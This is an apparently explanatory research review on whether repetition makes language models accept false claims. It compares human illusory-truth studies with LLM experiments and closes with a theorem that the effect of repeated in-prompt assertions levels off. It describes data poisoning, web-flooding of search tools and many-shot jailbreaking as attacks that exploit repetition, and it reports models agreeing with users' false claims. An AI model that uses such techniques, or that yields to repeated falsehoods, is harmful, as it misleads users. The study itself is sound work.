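# Whether repetition makes language models believe false claims, and what that means for data poisoning and jailbreaks

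## Repetition and belief in people and in language models

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before, even without new evidence. Psychologists first reported it in 1977 and have reproduced it many times since. Repetition is also common in the data that language models, which are programs trained to predict text, process. Some claims appear far more often than others in the text the models learn from and in the questions and documents users give them. Whether repetition alone makes a model treat a false claim as true is an open empirical question, and the answer may not be the same as for people.

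The effect of repetition matters to attackers because copying text costs almost nothing. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a worthless medicine could publish the same claim on a hundred websites and wait for the chatbot's search tool to fetch a few of them. A more patient attacker could plant the claim where developers will collect text for the next model, a practice known as data poisoning. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker repeats a behaviour instead of a claim, filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests so that the model complies too. These attacks are easy if the number of copies drives a model's output, but harder if only independent sources count, because the attacker then has to fake the independence as well. If the first few copies have most of the effect, a small campaign would work nearly as well as a large one.

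### The effect in people

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements came from politics, sports, the arts and other fields, and were plausible but unlikely to be known by most college students. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give as examples that lithium is the lightest metal, which is true, and that the capybara is the largest marsupial, which is false (it is a rodent). Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated at every session and others not. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the rest stayed the same. This rules out the possibility that people simply gave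 higher ratings with practice.

Repetition modestly increases how true people think a statement is. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies that report inflated effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The estimates for true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33) did not differ reliably. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary trivia and knowledge statements (0.41). Rewording a statement without changing its meaning did not weaken the effect, although only 16 of the 366 measurements tested this. *The trajectory of truth* (Henderson, Simons and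 Barr) found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month, though it was smaller at the longer delays.

Most of this research compares one earlier exposure with none, so it provides little evidence about campaigns that repeat a claim many times. Hassan and Barber tested more repetitions. In their first experiment, 51 people read trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting each one was. Each statement appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements, mixed with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. A second experiment, with 57 people, used up to 27 exposures.

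| Earlier exposures | Mean truth rating, experiment 1 | Mean truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first repetition adds the most to a statement's rating. In the second experiment, seeing a statement once before the test raised its average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, and a logarithm did fit the ratings better than a straight line, but the ratings levelled off more sharply than a logarithm would. If they had grown with the logarithm of one plus the number of exposures, they would have risen nearly four times as much between 1 and 27 exposures as between 0 and 1, rather than about equally. Beyond nine exposures, the differences were no longer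 statistically significant. The experiments used only true statements, but this matters less than it might seem, because participants mostly could not have known that the statements were true.

More repetition can backfire when people see a motive in it. Hassan and Barber recount an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief in the claim.

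Knowing the right answer does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition, though researchers disagree about how much it helps. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. Hassan and Barber cite one of the false statements from this work, that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Fazio's group explained the result with a model in which the feeling of ease comes first and people consult their knowledge only when that feeling is absent. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two experiments, with 324 people, in which the answers better fitted a model where people search their memory first and fall back on ease or guessing when the search fails. Repetition still had an effect in the first experiment, but it was smaller for blatant falsehoods (0.17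 standard deviations) than for plausible falsehoods (0.25) or truths (0.37).

The evidence on absurd claims is harder to interpret. Hassan and Barber count "The earth is a perfect square" among the statements that repetition makes more credible, while Ye and colleagues describe the effect as unreliable for extremely implausible statements. Both can be right, because the same increase in belief changes fewer answers when a claim is far below the point at which people call it true. Suppose that a person's sense of how true a claim is varies around an average with a standard deviation of 0.5, that the person answers "true" whenever it exceeds 0.5, and that repetition raises the average by 0.1 for every claim. For a claim with an average of 0.5, the share of "true" answers rises from 50% to 58%. For a claim with an average of −1, it rises from 0.13% to 0.26%, which no ordinary experiment would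 detect.

A fair comparison between kinds of claim has to match them for plausibility first. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, did this with 296 people. One exposure raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and that of equally implausible trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. Their main analysis found no significant difference between the two rises. Both averages stayed on the "false" side of the scale. Repetition can make a claim seem truer to someone who still rejects it.

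### Why repetition works

Most psychologists explain the effect by processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. On this account, a statement is easier to take in the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Two kinds of evidence support this account. Hassan and Barber note that statements in an easy-to-read font or clear speech seem truer even without repetition, and Ye and colleagues cite work in which the effect reversed once participants had learned to associate ease with falsehood. Unkelbach and Rom propose a related theory that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in a statement (such as "capybara" and "marsupial"), and that people judge well-connected statements to be true.

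The influence of ease also seems to depend on contrast. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, which describes an open collection of data on the truth effect, reports that the effect appears reliably only when people judge easy and difficult statements side by side. This matters when the test is used on language models, because a model often gets each question in a separate prompt, with no other statement for comparison.

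The main rival account holds that people are being fairly sensible. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, use a formal model to show that it is rational to believe repeated statements more when their source is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes. If the source were infallible, one hearing would settle the question and repetition would add nothing, while if it mostly told falsehoods, repetition should lower belief. In a simplified version of the reasoning, if a speaker chooses each statement independently and is twice as likely to choose a given true statement as a given false one, every repetition doubles the odds that the statement is true.

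Unlike the plain fluency account, this one predicts that the effect depends on how much of the surrounding information is true. Orchinik and colleagues showed 4,947 participants 16 news headlines, of which 12 were true for one group and only 4 for the other. Each group saw three true and three false headlines repeatedly. Their paper, *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, reports a substantially smaller effect in the group that saw mostly false headlines. A majority of that group showed no illusory truth effect, and some of them believed the repeated headlines less.

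There is also good evidence on the other side. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio ran three experiments with 718 people to test whether the number of sources affects belief. Participants read headlines three times, either in the same words or in the differing words of several news outlets, and either from one social media user or from several. Repetition raised belief by a similar amount in every condition, though a careful reasoner should have given more weight to several users than to one. Pillai and Fazio point out that people do respond to agreement between sources when they read everything in one sitting, as in a comment thread. In their own experiments, the repetitions were scattered among other headlines, so participants would have had to remember who had said what and count the sources.

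These results suggest that people adjust to how reliable their surroundings generally are but keep poor track of where a particular claim came from. The adjustment makes repetition a reasonably useful cue to truth in ordinary life, but anyone who can make one source look like many can exploit the poor tracking.

### When repetition is evidence

How much a repeated claim should move a reader depends on what produced the repetition, and a small calculation makes this exact. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.2, which is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that a certain kind of source is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then says to multiply the odds by three for each independent report:

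posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

One report raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. A second, independent report raises them to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. Five independent reports would raise the probability to 0.98.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it would appear whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the probability stays at 0.43, even after a thousand copies. Real cases often lie between copying and independence. For example, a second source might copy the first report half the time and otherwise check for itself, reporting the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Overall, it would then report the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Its report would multiply the odds by only 1.33,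 raising the probability to 0.50.

A new report therefore adds evidence only if it could have come out differently, which is hard to judge from its wording. Two reporters who each telephoned the hospital may write the same sentence, while a hundred paraphrases may all come from one press release. A language model that moves from 0.43 to 0.69 on seeing a second report has made no mistake if the report is independent. If the report is a copy, the model shows repetition bias, which is a preference for a claim because it occurs more often in the prompt, though no new source supports it. An experiment in which a model sides with the majority of the documents it is shown demonstrates a fault only if it also establishes that the extra documents added no evidence and that the model had some way to tell.

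### Prompt and weights

A claim can be repeated in a model's training data or in its prompt, and the two kinds of repetition work differently enough that a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

The prompt, or context, is the text that a model reads when it answers. It may include the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and documents that a search tool has fetched. Repeating a claim fifty times in the prompt can change the answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. The claim stops influencing the model once it is removed from the prompt, and it doesn't affect the answer another user gets to the same question. Because all fifty copies are in the prompt together, the model has the information it would need to notice that they are identical.

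Training changes a model's weights. The model predicts each passage piece by piece, and after each batch of text the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that text slightly more probable. A passage that occurs fifty times in the data leads to fifty such adjustments, usually far apart and separated by unrelated material. The ordinary procedure does not identify later copies as repeats. Developers commonly delete exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases can survive that filter. What the model learns this way stays in the weights after training, so it reaches every user, even when no copy of the claim is in the prompt.

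Pillai and Fazio distinguish between repetitions in a thread read in one sitting and repetitions scattered through a feed. Copies of a claim in a model's prompt resemble the first, and copies in its training data resemble the second. This is only an analogy, but it gives some reason to expect that a model could discount copies in its prompt more easily than copies in its training data.

### Measuring a model's credence

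Credence is the probability a person or model assigns to a claim. The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask it to rate how true a statement is from 1 to 6, just as people rate statements on a scale. The results are then easy to compare with human ratings. But the ratings are coarse and can shift with the wording of the request, and a model trained to be polite or cautious may give ratings that reflect that training.

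A second method measures the probability the model assigns to an answer instead of asking the model for a rating. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can ask where the Eiffel Tower is and see how likely "Paris" is. This method can detect changes in probability too small to alter the answer a user would see.

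Researchers can also compare the true answer directly with a chosen false one, using the log-likelihood difference:

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A positive value means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, a negative value means the reverse, and zero means the two are equally probable. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 and "Rome" 0.10, the difference between their natural logarithms is 2.08. If a prompt full of sentences placing the tower in Rome brings both answers to 0.40, the difference drops to zero, so the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" have fallen by a factor of eight. The measure is convenient because Bayes' rule can be written in the same unit. A report that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should shift the measure by log 3, about 1.10, towards the claim. A second independent report should shift it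 by another 1.10, and a copy of the first should not shift it.

None of these numbers cleanly measures how strongly a model believes a claim. The log-likelihood difference compares only two answers, so it can stay the same even when a model has moved most of its probability to "I don't know". Longer answers also tend to be less probable because they contain more pieces of text to predict. More seriously, a model's probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, and after fifty sentences about Rome the next city mentioned may well be Rome whether or not the tower is there. Repetition makes wording more predictable to a model, which is perhaps the nearest thing it has to fluency, but the model would not necessarily endorse a predictable sentence if a user asked whether it was true. Experimenters can reduce the confusion by asking in different words, setting a task that depends on the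 fact without naming it, and adding the same amount of unrelated text as a comparison.

Some philosophers and researchers deny that language models have beliefs, because a model continues text, can play a flat-earther as readily as an astronomer, and may change its answers when a question is rephrased. Others reply that believing something means speaking and acting as though it were true across a wide range of situations, and that a system which does this consistently has beliefs in the sense that matters for predicting it. The experiments on repetition do not depend on settling this dispute. Here "belief" means a credence that holds up across different wordings and tasks, with no claim about inner experience, and a durable belief is one that remains when the repeated text is no longer in the prompt. If a model answers "Rome" once, after fifty sentences that give "Rome" as the answer, it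 has changed its answer, but further tests are needed to show that anything else has changed.

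## The illusory truth test given to language models

The most direct way to compare models with people is to give both the same test, as *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) did with 1,000 people in the UK and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a now outdated version of GPT-3, with its own selection of statements. Running the model 1,000 times makes the averages more precise but doesn't reproduce the variety of 1,000 people.

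### Separating truth from other ratings

In the exposure phase, each participant rated 32 statements from 1 to 6, each on one of four attributes: how true, interesting, cheerful or important it was. In the test phase, they rated 32 statements, half of which they had already seen. The researchers wrote the full set of 100 statements themselves, including "London is closer to New York than to Rome" and "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". A repeated statement could be rated on the same attribute in both phases or on different ones, and the design covered all 16 combinations of exposure and test attributes.

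The extra attributes are included because familiarity can raise many kinds of ratings, including liking and importance. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. If a model gives higher ratings to anything it has already seen, its truth ratings will rise too, and researchers who measure only those will mistake this for an illusory truth effect. The effect counts as specific to truth only if exposure raises truth ratings more than the other ratings.

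A language model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so Griffin and colleagues rejected using separate prompts for exposure and testing. They also considered training GPT-3 further on the statements, which would leave a trace in its weights, but thought this closer to learning facts at school than to the psychologists' test. A third option was to add the test questions to the end of the exposure prompt, but GPT-3 rated lists reliably only when it wrote out each statement next to its rating, so every statement would have appeared twice and the prompt would have become very long. They settled on a new prompt that began with a recap of the first phase, in lines such as "Earlier you rated the interest of 'Most frogs are green' as I2: quite uninteresting".

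The table shows how much the rating of a statement near the middle of the scale changes when the participant has already rated that statement for a different attribute.

| Attribute rated in the test phase | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment (sad to cheerful) | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Only the two truth figures differ reliably from zero. GPT-3's shift is twice the human one, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.22 to 0.95 for GPT-3, 0.12 to 0.39 for humans), so the experiment doesn't show that the model was more susceptible than people.

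The size of the rise also depended on how true a statement seemed to begin with. Griffin and colleagues described this with a straight line, where r is the average rating without exposure and r′ the average rating after it:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the figure in the table. The tilt for truth was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in GPT-3, so exposure raised ratings more for statements that seemed false. By this formula, GPT-3's rating would rise by 0.81 for a statement that started at 2 but by only 0.27 for one that started at 5. From the same starting points, people's ratings would rise by about 0.49 and 0.04.

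GPT-3 may have reached averages similar to people's in a different way. Without any prior exposure, it gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of exposure also varied much more between statements in GPT-3 than in people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives further reason for caution about using models as simulated participants. It found that rewording scenarios changed human ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4's by only 0.42.

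### Was the model staying consistent with itself?

The effect disappeared in both people and GPT-3 when they had already rated the same statement for truth. The change was −0.07 in people and 0.00 in GPT-3, neither distinguishable from zero. Earlier research on people found the same thing, possibly because thinking about accuracy at the first encounter protects against the effect.

In GPT-3's case there is a simpler explanation. The recap included the earlier truth rating, so the model could read its previous answer just before giving the new one. If it copied that number every time, its ratings would not rise. The result is therefore consistent both with early truth ratings protecting the model and with the model just repeating its answers. People could also repeat their earlier ratings, but they would have to remember them.

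Later work makes the second explanation plausible. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and asked again. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when they hid its first answer and 13.1% when they left it visible. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Griffin's recap attributed the ratings to the model itself, with the words "Earlier you rated".

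Models don't blindly copy their earlier answers. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's answer to a very easy question (which of two numbers is even) with the wrong one, Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. But most of the statements in Griffin's test were much less clear-cut, so an earlier answer could have more influence. Repeating the test with the same recap but without the scores, or with the scores attributed to someone else, would settle whether it did.

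Earlier scores might also account for some of the rise in truth ratings. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade texts from 0 to 5 and added a random "prior score" below 4 to some of the prompts. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included a prior score, by up to 0.71 points on average, although part of the drop may come from the accompanying note that the text was a revision. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) similarly reports that a model's score for the coherence of a summary influenced the score it gave next for consistency.

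If an earlier interest or importance score pulled GPT-3's truth rating towards it, low truth ratings would tend to rise and high ones to fall, which fits the negative tilt. It fits the average rise less well, because the pull could raise truth ratings overall only if GPT-3 generally scored the other attributes higher than truth, and then earlier truth scores should have lowered the other scores. Interest did fall slightly, but sentiment and importance hardly moved, so carry-over between scores is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Griffin and colleagues pooled the different kinds of earlier rating, so we can't tell from their published averages whether truth ratings rose more after a high score than after a low one.

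### One claim in five news feeds

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, removed the scores from the exposure phase. They told each model it was a Twitter/X user and showed it five news feeds of four tweets each. One of Griffin's 100 statements appeared as a tweet in every feed, and the other 15 tweets each appeared once. The model chose whether to reshare each tweet, comment on it or ignore it. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on one attribute.

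The researchers ran this three times with each of ten sets of surrounding tweets per statement, on four models. They tested three of the models at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) and collected a total of 336,000 ratings. Identical prompts produced practically identical ratings, even at the higher temperature, so the total overstates the amount of independent data.

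The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's average truth rating from 3.82 to 4.79 and Qwen's from 3.40 to 4.41, on a scale where 4 means "uncertain" and 5 means "possibly true". Both averages moved from the false side of the scale to the true side, although 65 of the 100 statements were false. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, and it rated repeated statements as slightly less interesting.

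Qwen had the largest rise in truth ratings, but Bouleimen and colleagues classify the rise as a mere exposure effect because its importance ratings rose even more. They find an illusory truth effect in Gemma, because its truth ratings rose more than any others, and a small one in Llama, because only its truth ratings rose.

Gemma and Qwen are harder to classify than those labels suggest. In Griffin's experiment, ratings of the other attributes did not rise at all. Gemma would also fail by that standard, because its importance and sentiment ratings rose by more than half a point. Qwen may have a truth effect on top of a general one, because its truth ratings rose by 0.31 more than the average of the other three attributes, compared with 0.51 more for Gemma. The contrast between the models also depends on the statistical analysis. In a separate analysis at the higher temperature, which estimated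 the shift for a statement that a model would otherwise rate 4, Gemma's importance ratings rose by 0.88 and its truth ratings by 0.87. A point on the importance scale also may not mean as much as a point on the truth scale.

Ten of the statements were opinions, such as "Money can buy happiness", and the results for these give the distinction some support. Repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings for the opinions by 0.50 but made no reliable difference to Gemma's. Qwen seems to respond to familiarity in general, since it rated even opinions as truer after seeing them. But ten statements are few, so the safest conclusion is that repetition raised several kinds of ratings in both models, and that the effect on truth ratings stood out more in Gemma.

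### What else changed along with the number of repetitions

It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from repetition rather than from a single exposure. The experiment compared only statements that had appeared five times with statements that had not appeared at all. In people, the first exposure produces much of the effect. If that is also true of Gemma and Qwen, an attacker would gain little from the other four tweets.

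Everything a model did with the feeds stayed in the conversation when it rated the statements, so its own reactions could also have affected its ratings. In the sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues published, the repeated claim is that a small number of women see more colours because they have tetrachromatic vision. The claim appeared in five feeds. The model ignored it in the first three, reshared it in the last two, and then rated it 5, "possibly true". Gemma 3 stuck firmly to its own visible answers in Kumaran's experiment, so some of the rise may come from the model staying consistent with its earlier behaviour. Comparing claims that a model reshared with claims that it ignored would help to separate this effect from the effect of repetition.

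The surrounding tweets also affected ratings, and differences between feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variance, about the same as differences between the statements themselves (24.3%). Repetition, attribute and model together accounted for only 6.4%. In an analysis of the three models other than GPT-5-nano, the standard deviation between feeds was about one point, so the choice of surrounding tweets typically moved a rating about as far as five repetitions moved the truth ratings of Gemma and Qwen. The repetition effect still holds as an average over 100 statements and many feeds, but it does not reliably predict ratings in any single conversation. Bouleimen and colleagues could not say which features of the feeds made the difference.

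### False claims that gain acceptance without being stated

Adding text to a prompt can make a model more likely to accept a claim even if the text never mentions it. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy. They inserted a passage of 150 to 200 words about an unrelated everyday activity before some of the questions. The average probability of "accept" was 13.7% without a passage and 28.2% with one. It rose in all five models and, averaged across them, for all nine claims.

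The passages were not neutral, though. One of the false claims is that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes has to be changed every 500 hours. The example passage that Zheng and colleagues print describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent, complete changes of its lubricating fluid, and it repeats the point several times in different words. It never mentions turbines, but the machine is similar and has the same supposed problem, so someone who knew little about turbines might reasonably take the passage as weak evidence by analogy. Doubling the probability of a false claim on that basis still looks excessive.

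The same passages had almost no average effect on true claims about wind energy, which the models accepted with a probability of 88.6% without a passage and 88.8% with one. Extra text alone therefore probably doesn't make a model more agreeable. True claims had less room to rise, which can explain at most part of the difference. The passages multiplied the odds of accepting a false claim by about 2.5, and the same factor would have raised acceptance of the true claims to about 95%. The analogy is a more likely explanation, because the sawmill story resembles the false claim about frequent oil changes, while the matching true claim says only that geared turbines need lubricating oil. The wind-energy test lacked a useful control, a passage of the same length with no such resemblance.

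In another of their experiments, models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements from two options, one of which was always wrong. Favourable reviews of the wrong product's packaging, appearance and similar features raised the probability that models would choose it by 19 percentage points, and unfavourable reviews raised it by 17. This is close to a pure mere-exposure effect, since it made little difference whether the reviews were favourable.

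These results weaken the case that repetition is the cause whenever a model accepts a claim more readily after reading a prompt full of it. Copying a claim into a prompt five times also adds a good deal of text about the claim's subject, and related text can raise acceptance by itself. The two illusory truth experiments partly avoid this problem because the models rated old and new statements in the same prompt, so any general influence of the surrounding text would apply to both. However, they do not rule out an influence tied to the subject, since five tweets making a claim about women's colour vision repeat the subject as well as the claim. To isolate repetition, an experiment would need a comparison group of tweets on the same subject that neither state the claim nor resemble it.

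### Small models playing a role

Bouleimen and colleagues used four small models in the news-feed experiment because they were mainly interested in simulations with many agents, which need fast models. Their pilot also included a small reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, but they dropped it because its answers ran past the length limit. Neither they nor Griffin's group tested a large reasoning model. The four models gave four different patterns, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a fifth would behave. The null result for GPT-5-nano is also weak evidence about larger GPT-5 models, since other researchers have reported big shifts in GPT-5's stated beliefs over long discussions.

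The instructions also limit what the results show. A model told to act as a Twitter user may imitate how such a user would rate statements, which might include being swayed by repetition. Griffin's group considered a related possibility, that GPT-3 had learned the effect from human writing in which often-repeated statements tend to be treated as true. In either case, repetition could raise the ratings without changing how the model would answer an ordinary factual question. Comparing ratings given with and without the role would be an easy way to check.

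Some evidence suggests that neither size nor reasoning makes a model immune to what it has just read, but it comes from a different kind of task. Zheng and colleagues also gave models everyday workplace decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to try a new method on a few items first. With reasoning off, an account of failures at an unrelated organisation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of choosing the less cautious option from 50% to almost zero, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 41% to about 1%. When the researchers switched reasoning on in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, accounts of success moved its choices by 55 percentage points instead of 31. Many of the reasoning traces they examined included a remark that the account was limited evidence, but the model relied on it anyway.

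## One assertion repeated up to a thousand times in a prompt

The news-feed experiment stopped at five exposures, so it cannot show what fifty or a thousand would do. For *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated one sentence up to 1,000 times in a prompt. They argue that some answers will not change however many copies are added, and they proved that, under certain assumptions, the effect of further copies fades to nothing. This contradicts the common assumption that every repetition adds a little evidence, so that enough copies will change any answer. If a model treated each copy as an independent report that is three times as likely when the claim is true, 13 copies would overturn a million-to-one preference for the right answer.

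### Four turns and ten copies

Earlier experiments had made the assumption look plausible. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, built a dataset called Farm ("Fact to Misinform"), which pairs easy factual questions with false answers and arguments for them. They tested five models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on questions each model had first answered correctly. A simulated user stated the false answer, for example that the whale in the Bible swallowed Noah rather than Jonah, and then repeated it or argued for it for up to three more turns. After each turn, the researchers asked the question again, but left this check out of the conversation record.

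With plain repetition, ChatGPT answered 1.44 to 1.68 times as many questions wrong after four turns as after one, depending on the question set. For GPT-4, the factor was 1.42 to 2.00. These are modest increases for three extra turns. If each turn had misled a model on 5% of the remaining questions, the share of wrong answers would have nearly quadrupled, from 5% to about 19%. Xu and colleagues call GPT-4 nearly immune to repetition, which is consistent with a doubling if the share was small to begin with.

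The design also made an increase more likely. As soon as a model gave a wrong answer in the side check, the researchers ended the conversation and counted the model as misled on that question, so the share could never fall. Some later errors may have come simply from asking an unsure model several times. The side check was still useful because it showed that a model can agree with the user without changing its answer. ChatGPT did this at some point in a quarter to a half of its conversations.

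Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, repeated a false claim within a single prompt. They took trivia questions that a model could answer, such as who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and stated a false answer, such as Alfred Hitchcock, one, two, five or ten times before each question. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly.

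| Copies of the false sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

Two copies of the false sentence caused between 76% and 89% of the accuracy loss that ten copies did. In GPT-4o, the first copy lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and the second lowered it by another 16.2, so a false sentence that has little effect on a model when stated once may mislead it when stated twice.

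Adding any sentence at all caused part of the drop. A single unrelated sentence, on a topic such as the history of video recorders, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 95.8% and Mistral's to 86.6%. When the prompt asked for an answer that was true as well as exact, GPT-4o's accuracy with ten copies of the false sentence rose from 68.7% to 81.0%, while Mistral's rose only from 26.5% to 30.1%. GPT-4o had apparently followed some false sentences that it could have rejected.

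All four models also assigned higher probabilities to their wrong answers as the number of copies increased. Fastowski and Kasneci interpret this as the models becoming convinced, but it may only reflect that repeated wording is easier to predict. Either way, a developer can't rely on a model's uncertainty to detect this kind of manipulation, because the uncertainty falls as the false claim is repeated more.

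### Why an average levels off

Hu and colleagues used an even simpler prompt, in which only the number of assertions, N, changes. It consists of a question, then N identical assertions of one answer (such as "A. a Tree is true"), then the cue "Answer:", with no conversation in between.

To see what the copies do, it helps to know how a model combines information from different parts of a prompt. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a representation, for each one. It updates these representations layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads let a token draw on earlier tokens by taking a weighted average of information from them:

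head output = Σ wₜvₜ ÷ Σ wₜ, where wₜ = exp(sₜ)

Here vₜ is the information that token t supplies, and sₜ is a score for how relevant token t is to the token being updated. The feed-forward block then transforms the result. The last token's final representation determines the probabilities of the possible answers, so the repeated sentence can influence the answer only through these averages.

Suppose a single attention head gives the question a weight of 10 and each copy of the assertion a weight of 1. The question contributes +1, favouring the true answer, and each copy contributes −1, favouring the false one. With N copies, the output is the weighted average, (10 − N) ÷ (10 + N).

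| Copies | Copies' share of the weight | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 9% | +0.82 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 91% | −0.82 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −0.98 |

The output cannot go below −1, and after 1,000 copies, a million more would move it by less than 0.02. If the copies added up as evidence does, each one would move the output as far as the one before.

Whether the answer changes also depends on the rest of the model. Suppose the other components contribute a fixed amount, and the model gives the false answer when the total is negative. If they contribute −0.9, the first copy changes the answer. If they contribute +0.5, the answer changes at the 31st copy. If they contribute +1.5, the total never drops below +0.5, so no number of copies will change the answer. A head that gives the question little weight levels off much sooner. If the question's weight were 0.1 instead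 of 10, a single copy would have 91% of the total weight.

These cases match four patterns that Hu and colleagues found in real models. Some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many copies, some shifted a little and then stopped changing, and some did not change.

### The theorem

Real models have many heads and dozens of layers, and their weights depend on position, so the toy case doesn't prove the result for them. In their main theorem, Hu and colleagues show that for a whole model of the usual kind, the representation of a fixed token after the repeated block converges to a finite limit in every layer as N grows, so the answer probabilities converge too.

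The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model reads from left to right, and its context window is unlimited.
- Rotary position encoding is the only way it represents position. This common method rotates the numbers for each token by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them.
- Its activations, meaning the numbers in its representations, stay within a fixed bound.
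- Its normalisation and feed-forward steps are smooth enough that a small change in their input makes only a small change in their output.

The argument starts with the first layer. There, every copy has exactly the same representation, so the score between the last token and a given word in a copy depends only on the distance δ between them. Rotary encoding makes that score a sum of a limited number of waves:

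s(δ) = c + Σ [αᵢ cos(ωᵢδ) + βᵢ sin(ωᵢδ)]

The copies are evenly spaced, so adding more of them samples these waves at regular intervals. As the number of samples grows, each wave's average approaches a fixed value. The peaks and troughs cancel out unless the spacing matches the wave exactly, in which case every sample has the same value. The numerator and denominator of the head's output, each divided by the number of tokens, therefore approach fixed values, and so does the output. The feed-forward step preserves this convergence.

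In the next layer, the copies are no longer identical, because earlier copies have less text before them. But later copies become more and more alike, and Hu and colleagues show that the resulting error can be made arbitrarily small. The same argument then works for this layer and every later one.

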